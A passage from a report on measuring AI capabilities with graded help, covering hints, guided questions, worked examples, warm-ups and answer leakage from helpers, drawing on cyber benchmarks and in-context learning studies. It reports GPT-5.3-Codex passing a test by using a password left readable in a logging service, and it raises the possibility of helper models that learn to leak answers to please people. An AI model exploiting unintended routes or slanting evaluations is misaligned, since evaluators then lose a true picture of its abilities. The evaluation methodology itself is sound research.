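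These tests also showed that a run at the bottom step, which is meant to have no help, can include help by accident. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to find a flaw in a server's encryption. Instead it found a password in the messages of a logging service that OpenAI had left readable by mistake, which amounted to a strong hint. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model found the intended flaw, so the accidental help had hidden an existing capability. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded through a similar oversight and failed once OpenAI had fixed it. Even in a run with no intended help, an evaluator can tell such cases apart only by reading how the model succeeded.

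The cybersecurity evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) no longer include a comparison between hinted and unhinted runs, and they include no cyber range of the company's own. Some of the listed benchmarks give the model a fixed amount of help in every task. In each of ExploitGym's 869 challenges, the model receives a description of a software flaw and an input that already triggers it. SEC-Bench Pro has 183 tasks and gives much less help, mainly the relevant parts of the source code and the broad type of flaw. ExploitBench supplies the fix that programmers later made and awards partial credit for up to 16 stages of progress. Because these benchmarks differ in their problems as well as in the amount of help, isolating what the help contributed requires a test that varies the help on the same problem.

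Some of these tests have also become too easy for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a security laboratory that tests models for developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra succeeded on every attempt at a set of simulated network attacks, so hints could not raise its score there. Hints could still be informative on Irregular's tasks about evading detection, where Astra averaged 52 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

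### Questions that contain answers

A hint can also be a question. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. They ran each task in two modes. In unguided mode, the model gets only the task. In guided mode, it gets a series of smaller questions, one at a time, and the last one asks for the flag. Success rates in the two modes are directly comparable because both end with the same question. For guided runs, Zhang and colleagues also scored the share of questions that the model answered correctly.

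Without guidance, agents built on four of the eight models solved some tasks, but only tasks the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken a human team 24 hours and 54 minutes. Most attempts at the quick tasks succeeded, so the unguided agents had a fairly sharp limit, and the guided mode could be used to test whether help raised it.

In an example run with this guidance, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, had to get past a login system. It correctly named the file that contained a username and password, but answered incorrectly when asked which file contained the flaw in the second login check. The third question was which operator in that file was vulnerable, and its wording included the file's name, which was the answer GPT-4o had just missed. GPT-4o answered this question and the next one correctly, then retrieved the flag.

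GPT-4o therefore scored four out of five on the separate questions and full marks for the guided task. Those scores are accurate, but the guided success does not show that GPT-4o could have located the flaw on its own, because the questions included which file to inspect, that the fault lay in an operator, and that a certain type of value would get around it. However, Zhang and colleagues allowed only one submission per question, and GPT-4o might have corrected its mistake if it could have kept looking. An unguided run of the same task would help to show whether GPT-4o could find the flaw without hints, which is why the benchmark has both modes. The comparison would be imperfect, because in guided mode each question has its own limit on the number of steps the agent can take.

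Cybench's tasks come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and they are probably too easy for the best current models. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that models had fully solved most of the contest tasks it had gathered years earlier. It replaced them with 63 tasks that an earlier model had rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7 percent on those. Cybench's guided mode is still useful for testing smaller models and as a design for harder tasks.

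### Fixing the strength by rule

In OpenAI's tests and in Cybench, a person decided how much each hint would reveal, which makes it hard to compare a "rough plan" for one task with a "rough plan" for another. Two recent papers on training models offer more explicit rules for deciding this.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, trained small models on competition mathematics, using a frozen copy of the same model as the teacher. The student attempted each problem without seeing a hint. The teacher saw a hint and scored each successive piece of the student's text, and training moved the student's predictions towards the teacher's. These experiments therefore measured how well different hints work for teaching. But the hints would also suit a test that gives a model hints of increasing strength, because the researchers wrote a specification for each level and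 had a large language model write hints for 29,434 problems to that specification.

The weakest hint gives only the category of the problem. It may not contain a method, a number or a verb such as "solve" or "convert". The next level gives a single way of looking at the problem without naming a method. The same sentence must also fit another problem in the category that needs a different method. The third level names a strategy. It must mention at least one method, theorem or tool that a student could look up, but may not include numbers from the problem, intermediate results or a sequence of steps. The top level is the full solution. A separate condition gives only the final answer, without reasoning.

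One of their problems asks for the order of $2^{3009}$, $3^{2006}$ and $5^{1003}$. An attentive reader learns nothing new from the category hint, "Elementary algebra: ordering of exponential terms with different bases and exponents". The next stronger hint is to put the terms into a common form so that only one thing varies. The named strategy is to rewrite each term with a common exponent, the greatest common divisor of the original exponents, and compare the bases. That exponent is 1003, so the terms become $8^{1003}$, $9^{1003}$ and $5^{1003}$, and the order is obvious.

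Under these rules, "Use Fermat's little theorem" counts as a named strategy for the earlier problem about the remainder of $2^{1003}$, but "Note that $2^{1000}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 101" does not, because it contains numbers from the problem and an intermediate result.

Rules do not remove leakage entirely. Tian and colleagues checked the hints for 1,200 problems and found none that stated the answer outright, but 17 of the named strategies (1.4 percent), 4 of the ways of looking at the problem and 1 of the categories stated a conclusion that settled it. When a much smaller model wrote the hints under the same rules, these figures rose to 50, 31 and 2. Leakage therefore depends on which model writes the hints as well as on the rules, and it is most common in the strongest hints. These counts may be too low, because the model that checked the hints also wrote the main set.

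*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used looser definitions but automated the whole graded procedure. The method addresses the stall described earlier, in which a problem contributes nothing to training if every attempt in a group fails. The model being trained reads a reference solution and writes a hint at one of three levels. The lowest level points to the key concept, the middle gives more direction on the method, and the highest gives detailed guidance but must leave the model to finish the solution. The program first runs a group of attempts, usually eight, without a hint. If they all fail, it raises the hint level until at least one attempt succeeds or no levels remain.

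The highest of these levels amounts to a procedure, and Tian and colleagues' scale has no such level. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases $b$ above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The strongest hint is to write the two numerals as $b+7$ and $9b+7$, subtract a multiple of the first from the second so that $b$ disappears, and list the divisors of the constant that remains. The hint does not state the answer, but the student only has to calculate that the constant is $-56$, that its divisors above 16 are 28 and 56, and that the bases are therefore 21 and 49, which add up to 70.

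Raising the hint level until the model succeeds is sensible in training, where the aim is to obtain a success, but it gives a biased measurement. Suppose that a model solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts and that the hints are worthless. With eight attempts at each level, it has a 34 percent chance of succeeding with no hint, and a 47 percent chance of failing at first and then succeeding at one of the three hinted levels. Almost half the time, an evaluator using this procedure would credit a hint with a success that came from more attempts. Evaluators should therefore run the same number of attempts at every level, regardless of earlier results, as OpenAI did within each scenario.

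### What success at each step supports

Taken together, these schemes give a scale that runs from no help to the full solution.

| Help given | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model can do the whole task in this test setup | How reliably, unless there were many attempts |
| Category, or a way of looking at the problem | The model can choose a method and carry it out | Whether it would have seen the problem that way alone |
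| Named strategy | The model can recall the method and fit it to the case | Whether it would have thought of the method |
| Procedure | The model can carry out the steps and join them up | Whether it could have planned them |
| Partial solution | The model can understand, complete and use someone else's work | Whether it could have produced the decisive part |
| Full solution | The model can follow and reproduce a solution | Nearly everything about solving the problem |

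Success with a category hint is good evidence that the hint revealed a capability, because the model could have read the category from the problem itself. Naming a strategy could reveal a capability or confer one, depending, as with Fermat's theorem, on whether the method ever appears in the model's unaided attempts. The same check works for a procedure or a partial solution, but the more detailed the help, the less likely the model is to have produced the same thing alone.

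A model that fails even with the solution in front of it has some difficulty other than finding the solution, such as not reading its instructions or not handling its tools. This seems to have happened with the older models that had OpenAI's solver code and did not read it properly, so it would be a mistake to attribute their unaided failures on the retailer network to a lack of hacking skill alone. Success with strong hints confirms that the task is solvable in the test environment, which makes failures with weaker hints easier to interpret.

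### Why the steps are not equally spaced

Hints can be ranked by strength, but the differences between them cannot be measured on a common scale, because how much a stronger hint helps depends on the model as well as the hint. On OpenAI's range, moving from the goal to a plan produced no extra solutions, but moving from the plan to partial code took o3 and o4-mini from never succeeding to succeeding often. On the retailer network, even the code made no difference to o1's result.

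How much work a hint leaves also depends on the problem. In the exercise on ordering powers, the named strategy leaves only some school arithmetic. In a hard geometry problem, a hint that names a theorem may leave an hour's work, even though both hints follow the same rule and sit at the same level. A hint's length is no better a measure of how much it gives away. Tian and colleagues' full solutions averaged 657 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), compared with 39 for the named strategies and 18 for the categories. The bare answers averaged only 7, yet a bare answer contains everything an automatic scorer checks.

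Stronger help is not always more useful. In Tian and colleagues' main runs, the two larger models did better when taught with the best of the partial hints than with full solutions, by 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points, while the smallest model did slightly better with full solutions. These differences are small and concern teaching, but a hint during a test could also distract a model from a method that suits it better. A model might succeed when given a way of looking at the problem and then fail when given a named strategy. Evaluators will notice this only if they run every step instead of stopping at the first success.

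For the same reasons, the average number of hints a model needs is a poor summary. The steps can be numbered from 0 (no help) to 6 (the full solution), counting the two weakest kinds of hint separately. A model that solves half the tasks alone and needs a procedure (step 4) for the other half then has an average of 2. So does a model that needs a way of looking at the problem (step 2) for every task. Only the first model can do any of the tasks without help, which is a large difference if the tasks are dangerous. It is better to report the success rate at each step, with the number of attempts and the text of the hints.

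## Worked examples: recognising a task or learning it

A worked example is hard to place on this scale because it gives a complete solution to a different problem. How much it contributes depends on what the model already knew. Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a fourth with no label. A model that has read many reviews only has to recognise that the task is to classify sentiment. If the labels instead follow a rule the evaluator made up, the model has to learn that rule from the examples.

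Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call it task recognition when a model uses examples to identify a task it already knows, and task learning when it picks up a new rule connecting inputs to labels. They make the difference exact. Let the examples be pairs of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and let $x$ be the new input. A model that only recognises the task satisfies

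$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

The right-hand side contains all the inputs and labels but not how they are paired. Shuffling the labels among the examples would therefore make no difference to such a model, whereas a model that learns the task needs correct pairs.

Worked examples reveal an existing capability when they help a model recognise a task it can already do, but they confer something new when the model learns from them, even if that is only a new name for a familiar category.

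### Recognition as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain how a model could recognise a task without anyone having trained it to learn from examples. Most documents keep to one theme. A short biography, for instance, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts text well has to infer the theme of a document from its opening, and the same inference can identify the task behind a list of examples. In a simplified form that treats the examples as independent, Bayes' rule gives

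$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{task}) \prod_i P(\text{example}_i \mid \text{task}).$$

One of their prompts reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives a probability of 0.2 to the task "state the nationality" and 0.8 to "state the occupation", and that each example has a probability of 0.5 under the nationality task and 0.05 under the occupation task. After one example, the odds are $0.2 \times 0.5$ to $0.8 \times 0.05$, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of nationality. After two, they are 25 to 1, a probability of 96 percent. If the model would answer "Polish" 90 percent of the time under the nationality task and 5 percent of the time under the occupation task, the two examples raise the probability of "Polish" from 22 to 87 percent.

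Neither example mentions Curie or Poland. The model knew her nationality from the start, and the examples only settled which question it was answering.

The formula also implies that recognition cannot find a task that starts with a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by the evidence from any number of examples still gives zero. Xie and colleagues assume that the task was among those behind the training data. They prove that, if the task is distinct enough from the others, the model's predictions become as good as possible given enough examples. They then trained small models on artificial text generated from five hidden themes. Accuracy rose with the number of examples when the prompt came from one of those themes, but the examples did not help when it came from a new one. The demonstration is clean, but it covers an artificial setting with only five themes.

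Natural language is less restrictive, because its parts can be recombined. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, analyse an ideal predictor trained on text generated from reusable operations, such as "the capital of" or a conversion between units. They prove that the total number of mistakes it makes across the examples is bounded, up to a constant factor, by the length of the task's description in those operations plus a term for the complexity of expressing repetition. A task that chains two familiar conversions has a short description, so a few examples are enough even if the task never appeared in training. This falls between recognition and learning, because the model already had the operations but needed the examples to show how to combine them. The quick learner in the second section may be an example of this.

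### Changing the labels

Three experiments from 2022 and 2023 altered the labels to try to separate recognising a task from learning it. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but an evaluator could still use the designs.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels on the examples in a prompt, normally 16 of them, with random ones. They tested six language models with up to 175 billion parameters, each with two methods of reading off a prediction, on 26 datasets, though they ran the two largest models on only six of these. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Most of the benefit of the examples remained, so that portion could not have come from the correct pairing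 of inputs and labels.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when predictions were read off in the ordinary way. The examples apparently showed the models what kind of text to expect and which answers were available, much as a format instruction does. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks at test time if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, but did learn in the looser sense of adapting to the format and the range of answers.

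There were exceptions to the averages. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score of the model GPT-J by nearly 14 points. The overall result also shows only that the models did not need the pairing on tasks they could already do, such as sentiment. It does not show how they would have handled an unfamiliar task.

Pan and colleagues tested this by removing the meaning from the labels. On 16 classification datasets, they compared correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as 0 and 1. For the abstract condition, they removed every description of the task from the prompt. They also randomly reassigned the abstract labels to the classes for each test item, because models tend to associate 0 with "negative". The models came from three families and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

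With random labels, which permit only recognition, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they saw, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary codes as with the real labels. Progress was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

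This is good evidence that the larger models used the pairs, but they learned only a modest amount from them. The models could already tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one. Two labels allow only two possible codes, so once a model has identified the distinction, it needs just one bit of information to choose between them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to a concept from its training.

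Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested models with examples that contradicted their earlier training. They swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative", but scored the answers by the original labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score, and one that follows them falls below 50 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, so it gave the swapped label 77.5 percent of the time. The older GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, a 2023 study of LLaMA and Falcon models, found that they usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the most examples tested, so the influence of earlier training could persist.

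A model that fails to follow flipped labels may still be able to learn from labelled examples. Google's Flan-PaLM models, which had extra training in following instructions, never scored below chance on flipped labels, whereas one of the original PaLM models fell to 31 percent. Yet Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". It could learn what new labels meant from the examples, but it did not use "positive" to mean "negative". An evaluator who ran only the flipped test would have wrongly concluded that Flan-PaLM lacked the ability to learn labels from examples.

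Wei and colleagues also provide the best evidence that models can learn a rule rather than a code. They gave the largest models lists of numbers sorted into two groups by an arbitrary linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. The models classified new lists better than chance. They may already have known many such rules, but they could only work out which one applied from the examples.

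*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) associates the two processes with different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. It tests whether the processes are independent by disabling each set of heads while the labels are flipped. If this method also works on the largest models, an evaluator might be able to tell which process produced a particular success. For now, changing the labels is easier and needs no access to the model's internals.

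### A language from one book

Sentiment labelling is a poor test of whether assistance confers a new capability, because models are already so familiar with the underlying skill. Translating a language the model has never seen is a better test. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark that tests models on translation between English and Kalamang, a Papuan language. According to *Cartridges* (2025), Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web. The model receives a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Someone who has never seen a Kalamang word cannot work out its meaning by reasoning alone, so a good translation has to draw on these materials.

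Tanzer and colleagues suggested that models could learn to translate from the linguistic knowledge in the book. The book contains both explanations of the grammar and more than a thousand translated example sentences. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave each kind of content separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could take in the whole book at once. They scored its translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which measures the overlap of letters and words with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

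| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole grammar book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Sentence pairs from the book, word list and the same 400 pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |

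Gemini translated into English as well with only the book's translated examples, which make up less than a fifth of it, as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book. That advantage shrank to 0.7 points when Aycock and colleagues laid the examples out more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence. They also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's sentence pairs alone, and it came within 0.2 points of Gemini's score with the whole book when translating into Kalamang.

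The explanations alone roughly doubled the score. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the explanations quote many Kalamang words and, across their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt. The analysis covers a limited number of prompts and a single model, so it can't rule out a small contribution from grammar. A separate test asked for a grammatical analysis of each Kalamang sentence. Adding a list of the language's grammatical features, drawn from a database, to the examples raised accuracy from 45.4 to 46.1 percent, while accuracy with the whole book was only 40.1 percent. Perhaps Gemini could use grammar in the form of a list, but a gain of 0.7 points is weak evidence.

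Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, reached a similar result with newer but much smaller models. For each test sentence, a program retrieved dictionary entries, similar translated sentences and passages of grammar. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on other languages, in several versions that each lacked one of these materials in both training and testing. The version with everything scored 34.6 from English into Kalamang. Leaving out the grammar lowered this to 33.2, leaving out the sentences to 27.3, and leaving out the dictionary to 26.3. With no materials the score was 17.0. (These scores use chrF, a related measure that ignores whole words, so they are not comparable with the table.)

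One example shows what the materials contributed. The reference translation of a Kalamang sentence was "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." With no materials, the trained model wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound." It had copied the name and made up a fluent sentence around it, which shows that a model can score above zero without any knowledge of Kalamang. With the materials, it wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

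The same study helps to separate the model's own ability from what the materials supplied. After reinforcement learning, the model's score rose from 25.6 to 34.6 with the materials and from 14.7 to 16.9 without them. The training contained no Kalamang, and most of the improvement appeared only when the model had the materials. The model had become better at using a dictionary and imitating a sentence pattern, but it still got the Kalamang words from the prompt.

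Kalamang is therefore a clear case of conferral, but saying that Gemini "learned Kalamang grammar from a book" would go beyond the evidence, which mostly shows that it could combine vocabulary and sentence patterns it was given. Under the working definition, the model can translate Kalamang to this modest standard only relative to a budget that includes the book.

The case also depends on the language being new to the model, which may not remain true. The Kalamang grammar has been openly available since 2022, so a model trained later could have seen it in training. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) avoids this problem by using a 373-page grammar of Kanuri that nobody had digitised. The researchers scanned it and corrected the text by hand, so the models could not have been trained on this book, although they could have been trained on other Kanuri text. An evaluator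 who cannot find such a book should at least run the test without materials and read the answers.

### When the answer picks the examples

Šnajdr and colleagues used a program that chose example sentences by their similarity to the sentence to be translated, without consulting the correct translation. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, used the answer to choose examples, so a success in their work means something different.

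Cui and Sachan adapted Vygotsky's idea of a gap between unaided and guided performance. They divided questions into three zones: those a model solves without examples, those it solves only with them, and those it fails either way. They tested eight Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K, the school-level word problems mentioned earlier, and on EZStance, in which a model decides whether a text is in favour of something, against it or neutral.

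Which questions fall into the middle zone depends on which examples the model sees, so Cui and Sachan searched for the best examples for each question. They first collected candidates, choosing some because their answers resembled the correct answer. They then built a set of eight, at each step adding the candidate that made the correct answer most probable. With these examples, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on GSM8K as the two 70-billion-parameter models. A standard method that chooses examples by similarity scored about 20 points lower on average across the two datasets.

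This method was meant to estimate how much a model could gain from ideal examples, and it is reasonable for that. But it doesn't reliably show what the model could already do, because someone who knows the answer can convey it through the choice of examples, even if every example is accurate and none mentions the question.

Suppose a model cannot tell whether a text is in favour, against or neutral, and its guess varies at random with the examples in the prompt. For each text, an evaluator with the answer key tries ten sets of examples and keeps the one that works best. The chance that at least one set produces the right answer is $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or 98 percent. The model would get about a third of the questions right without examples, and nearly all the rest, about 65 percent of the total, would land in the middle zone, although the model understood none of them. In practice the evaluator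 need not rely on luck, since a prompt in which most examples are labelled "favor" may push the model towards that answer.

On GSM8K a lucky guess is much less likely, but the choice of examples can carry information in another way, because the examples include step-by-step solutions. A search for solutions like the correct one can turn up a problem that differs from the test question only in its story and numbers. The model then receives something close to the recipe in the second section.

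Cui and Sachan did not measure how much of their middle zone came from leakage of this kind, but some of their results suggest that it is not all leakage. When they later fine-tuned a model on GSM8K, it learned questions in the middle zone more easily than those in the failing zone, so the zones at least partly reflect difficulty. They also built a statistical model that predicted, from the question alone, whether a model would solve it when given examples. Given one solved and one unsolved question, the statistical model ranked the solved one higher about 82 percent of the time on GSM8K and 66 percent on EZStance. Cui and Sachan suggest that success on EZStance depends more on the particular examples. The same result would be expected if the choice of examples gave away one of three possible answers, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

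The middle zone probably also contains some simple format failures. The unaided prompts gave almost no instructions, so without an example they may not have shown the model what an acceptable answer looked like. One label therefore covers questions where the examples fixed the format, identified the task, taught a method or leaked the answer.

An evaluator can remove this leak by choosing examples without using the test item's answer. For example, the choice can be based on similarity to the question or on performance on a separate set of practice questions. Examples chosen this way may still help a great deal.

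### Warm-up problems

A case is borderline when the evaluator has the model solve an easier problem first. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model has failed to find the remainder when $2^{1003}$ is divided by 101. The evaluator asks it for the remainder when $2^{14}$ is divided by 11. Since $2^{10}$ leaves remainder 1, the model reduces the problem to finding the remainder of $2^4$ and answers 5. The evaluator repeats the original question without comment, and the model now correctly answers 8.

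The model produced all of the mathematics. The warm-up did not include a solution, as a worked example would have, or mention Fermat, as a named strategy would have. This is good evidence that the model had the method before the warm-up but had failed to apply it. On the Bayesian account, the warm-up made the model more likely to use an approach it already knew.

But the evaluator, who knew the solution, chose a warm-up with a prime divisor and an exponent just above a multiple of 10. Asking it immediately before the hard question implied that the same method would work for both. Noticing that a smaller case has the same structure is often the main step in solving a hard problem, so the warm-up supplied that step as well as revealing that the model already knew the method.

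Details of the warm-up can change how a later success should be interpreted. If the model solves the warm-up by calculating that $2^{14}$ is 16,384 and dividing, it has not used the method, so a later success needs another explanation. If the evaluator confirms that 5 is correct, the model also learns that its approach was sound. If the evaluator had chosen $2^{13}$ instead, the warm-up's answer would have been 8, the same as the answer to the real question.

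Telling the model "Before you answer, make up a simpler version of this problem and solve it" is a fairer test of whether it could have found the connection. This instruction is general enough to suit every task in a set, as METR's rule requires, and it leaves the choice of the simpler problem to the model. If the model succeeds with the evaluator's warm-up but fails with this instruction even over many attempts, it probably needed the evaluator to choose the simpler problem.

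## How a helper gives the answer away

Answer leakage occurs when the model gets the solution to a test item, or a decisive part of it, from the helper. In a mild case, an evaluator chooses a warm-up problem with the solution in mind, which passes on part of that solution without stating it. A helper who knows the answer and talks to the model while it works can leak far more, often without noticing.

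### Routes from helper to model

Suppose a helper is working with a model on the earlier problem of finding the remainder when $2^{1003}$ is divided by 101. The helper knows that the answer is 8 and how to get it. After each of the invented exchanges below, the helper could sincerely say that the model did the work.

A helper may state part of the solution while trying to do something else, such as encourage the model. Suppose the model gets stuck and the helper says, "You're nearly there, you only have the last three factors of 2 to deal with." This tells the model that the first thousand factors no longer matter, and recognizing that is the key step.

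A leading question can also give the answer away, even when it sounds open-ended. "What do you notice about $2^{100}$?" reveals part of the method, because $2^{100}$ doesn't appear in the problem and only someone who knew the method would pick out that power. Cybench's question about the vulnerable operator similarly gave away the file GPT-4o had failed to find by naming it.

Helpers also react to wrong attempts. The model answers 4, and the helper asks, "Are you sure? Look at the exponent again." The model changes its answer to 8, and the helper says, "Good, write that up." If the helper asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, the model can tell whether an answer is right by whether the helper asks. By mentioning the exponent, the helper has also told the model where to find the mistake.

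An evaluator can leak the answer without talking to the model, by choosing which attempt to score. Suppose two of five runs reach the correct answer, 8, and the evaluator scores one of them, writing in the log, "Run 4 had the clearest working, so we scored that one." The evaluator may be sincere, but correct working tends to look clearer to someone who knows it is correct. Because the evaluator's knowledge of the answer affects only the choice of run, nothing in the transcript of run 4 looks suspicious.

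Repeated correction can supply the whole answer. Suppose the helper says only "too high" or "too low" after each wrong guess, and the model guesses 50, 25, 12, 6, 9, 7 and finally 8, which is correct. The remainder must be between 1 and 100, so anyone who keeps halving the range will find it within seven guesses, without any number theory. A tester might log this as "After some back-and-forth, the model reached the correct answer", which omits the helper's corrections.

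### Socrates, Clever Hans and facilitated communication

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave who has never studied geometry, to show that learning is recollection and that his questions bring out knowledge the slave already had. The slave has to find the side of a square with twice the area of one with two-foot sides. He first doubles the side, which gives four times the area. He then tries three feet, which gives nine square feet when he needs eight, and admits that he is stuck. Socrates then draws the diagonals and asks whether each one cuts its square in half. The slave counts the halves and finds that the square on the diagonal has the right area.

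The slave contributes by checking each step, and his two wrong answers show that he isn't simply agreeing with Socrates. But Socrates introduces the diagonal, which is the solution. The required side is about 2.83 feet, so the slave would not have found it by trying whole numbers. Socrates compares the slave's new opinions to a dream and says they will become knowledge only if somebody questions him many more times in different ways.

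Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him both when the questioner knew the answer and when the questioner did not. When Hans had to tap out a written number, he was right 98 percent of the time if the questioner had seen it and 8 percent if not. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count was right, which signaled Hans to stop. Pfungst kept making these movements even after he discovered them and tried to suppress them, so neither good faith nor a warning does much to stop a helper from leaking the answer.

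In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak, often someone with autism, while that person types. The method spread quickly in the early 1990s because many users seemed to produce fluent sentences. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a test with twelve users at an autism programme in New York State. The user and the facilitator each looked at a picture that the other could not see, and the user then typed the name of their own picture with the facilitator's support. Users typed correct names only when both pictures were the same. When the pictures differed, some of the typed words named the facilitator's picture.

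This test is decisive because the user and the facilitator see different pictures. If both see a key and the user types "key", either of them could have produced the word. If the facilitator sees nothing and the typing fails, leakage becomes more likely, but a defender of the method can blame the user's nerves or poorer support from the facilitator. Now suppose the user sees a key, the facilitator sees a cup, and the typed word is "cup". Nervousness could explain an error or a blank, but not the name of a picture only the facilitator had seen, so the word must have come from the facilitator.

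This result shows whose words were typed. It does not show that the users understood nothing or could not communicate in some other way. The same logic applies to a model with a helper, and a later section describes using deliberately mismatched helpers as a control.

### Explanations that contain the answer

When the helper is itself a language model, its explanations can give away the answer in ordinary prose. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score that accounts for this. In the paper's set-up, a model or a person answers a question and explains the answer, and an observer then tries to predict that answer. A good explanation should help the observer, but an explanation that just repeats the answer would help too.

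The observer, also a language model, makes three predictions for each item $i$. Let $a_i$ be 1 if it predicts correctly from the question and the explanation together, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same for the question alone, and $k_i$ for the explanation alone. If the observer can name the answer without even seeing the question ($k_i = 1$), the explanation counts as leaking. The score is

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}(a_i-b_i)+\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}(a_i-b_i)\right],$$

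where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of non-leaking and leaking explanations. Because the two groups count equally, a large group of leaking explanations cannot drown out a small group of useful ones, or hide the fact that the small group is useless.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. For those 90, the explanations raise the observer's correct predictions from 60 to 90. For the other 10, they lower them from 5 to 4. The overall gain is 29 points, but the adjusted score is only about 12, because it averages the leaking group's 33-point gain with the other group's 10-point loss.

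Explanations written by people leaked about 85 percent of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97 percent on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With human explanations, the observer was right on 98.4 percent of the SNLI items, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 points. With one model's explanations, the observer was 93.7 percent accurate, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that did not leak were misleading.

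Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a defect, since people naturally mention their conclusion when they explain it. They also found that human raters preferred explanations that gave the answer away. A helper model rewarded in training for pleasing people might therefore learn to leak answers, which would spoil a test even if it suited most customers.

An evaluator can borrow part of this method by showing the model the helper's message without the question. If the model still produces the right answer, the message contained it. This check takes little effort, but it finds only complete leaks. The sentence "Note that $2^{1000}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 101" supplies the hardest step but would pass, because nobody could get from it to 8 without knowing the question. The automatic observer also missed some complete leaks. Hase and colleagues read 214 explanations that the observer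 had passed and found that 87 gave the answer away.

### Teachers and tutors

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, had a teacher model explain questions to a student model and took some care to keep the answers out of the explanations. On GSM8K, where a full solution ends in the answer, the teacher gave only the first step. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the explanations consisted of relevant facts, and the researchers checked a sample by hand for explicit answers.

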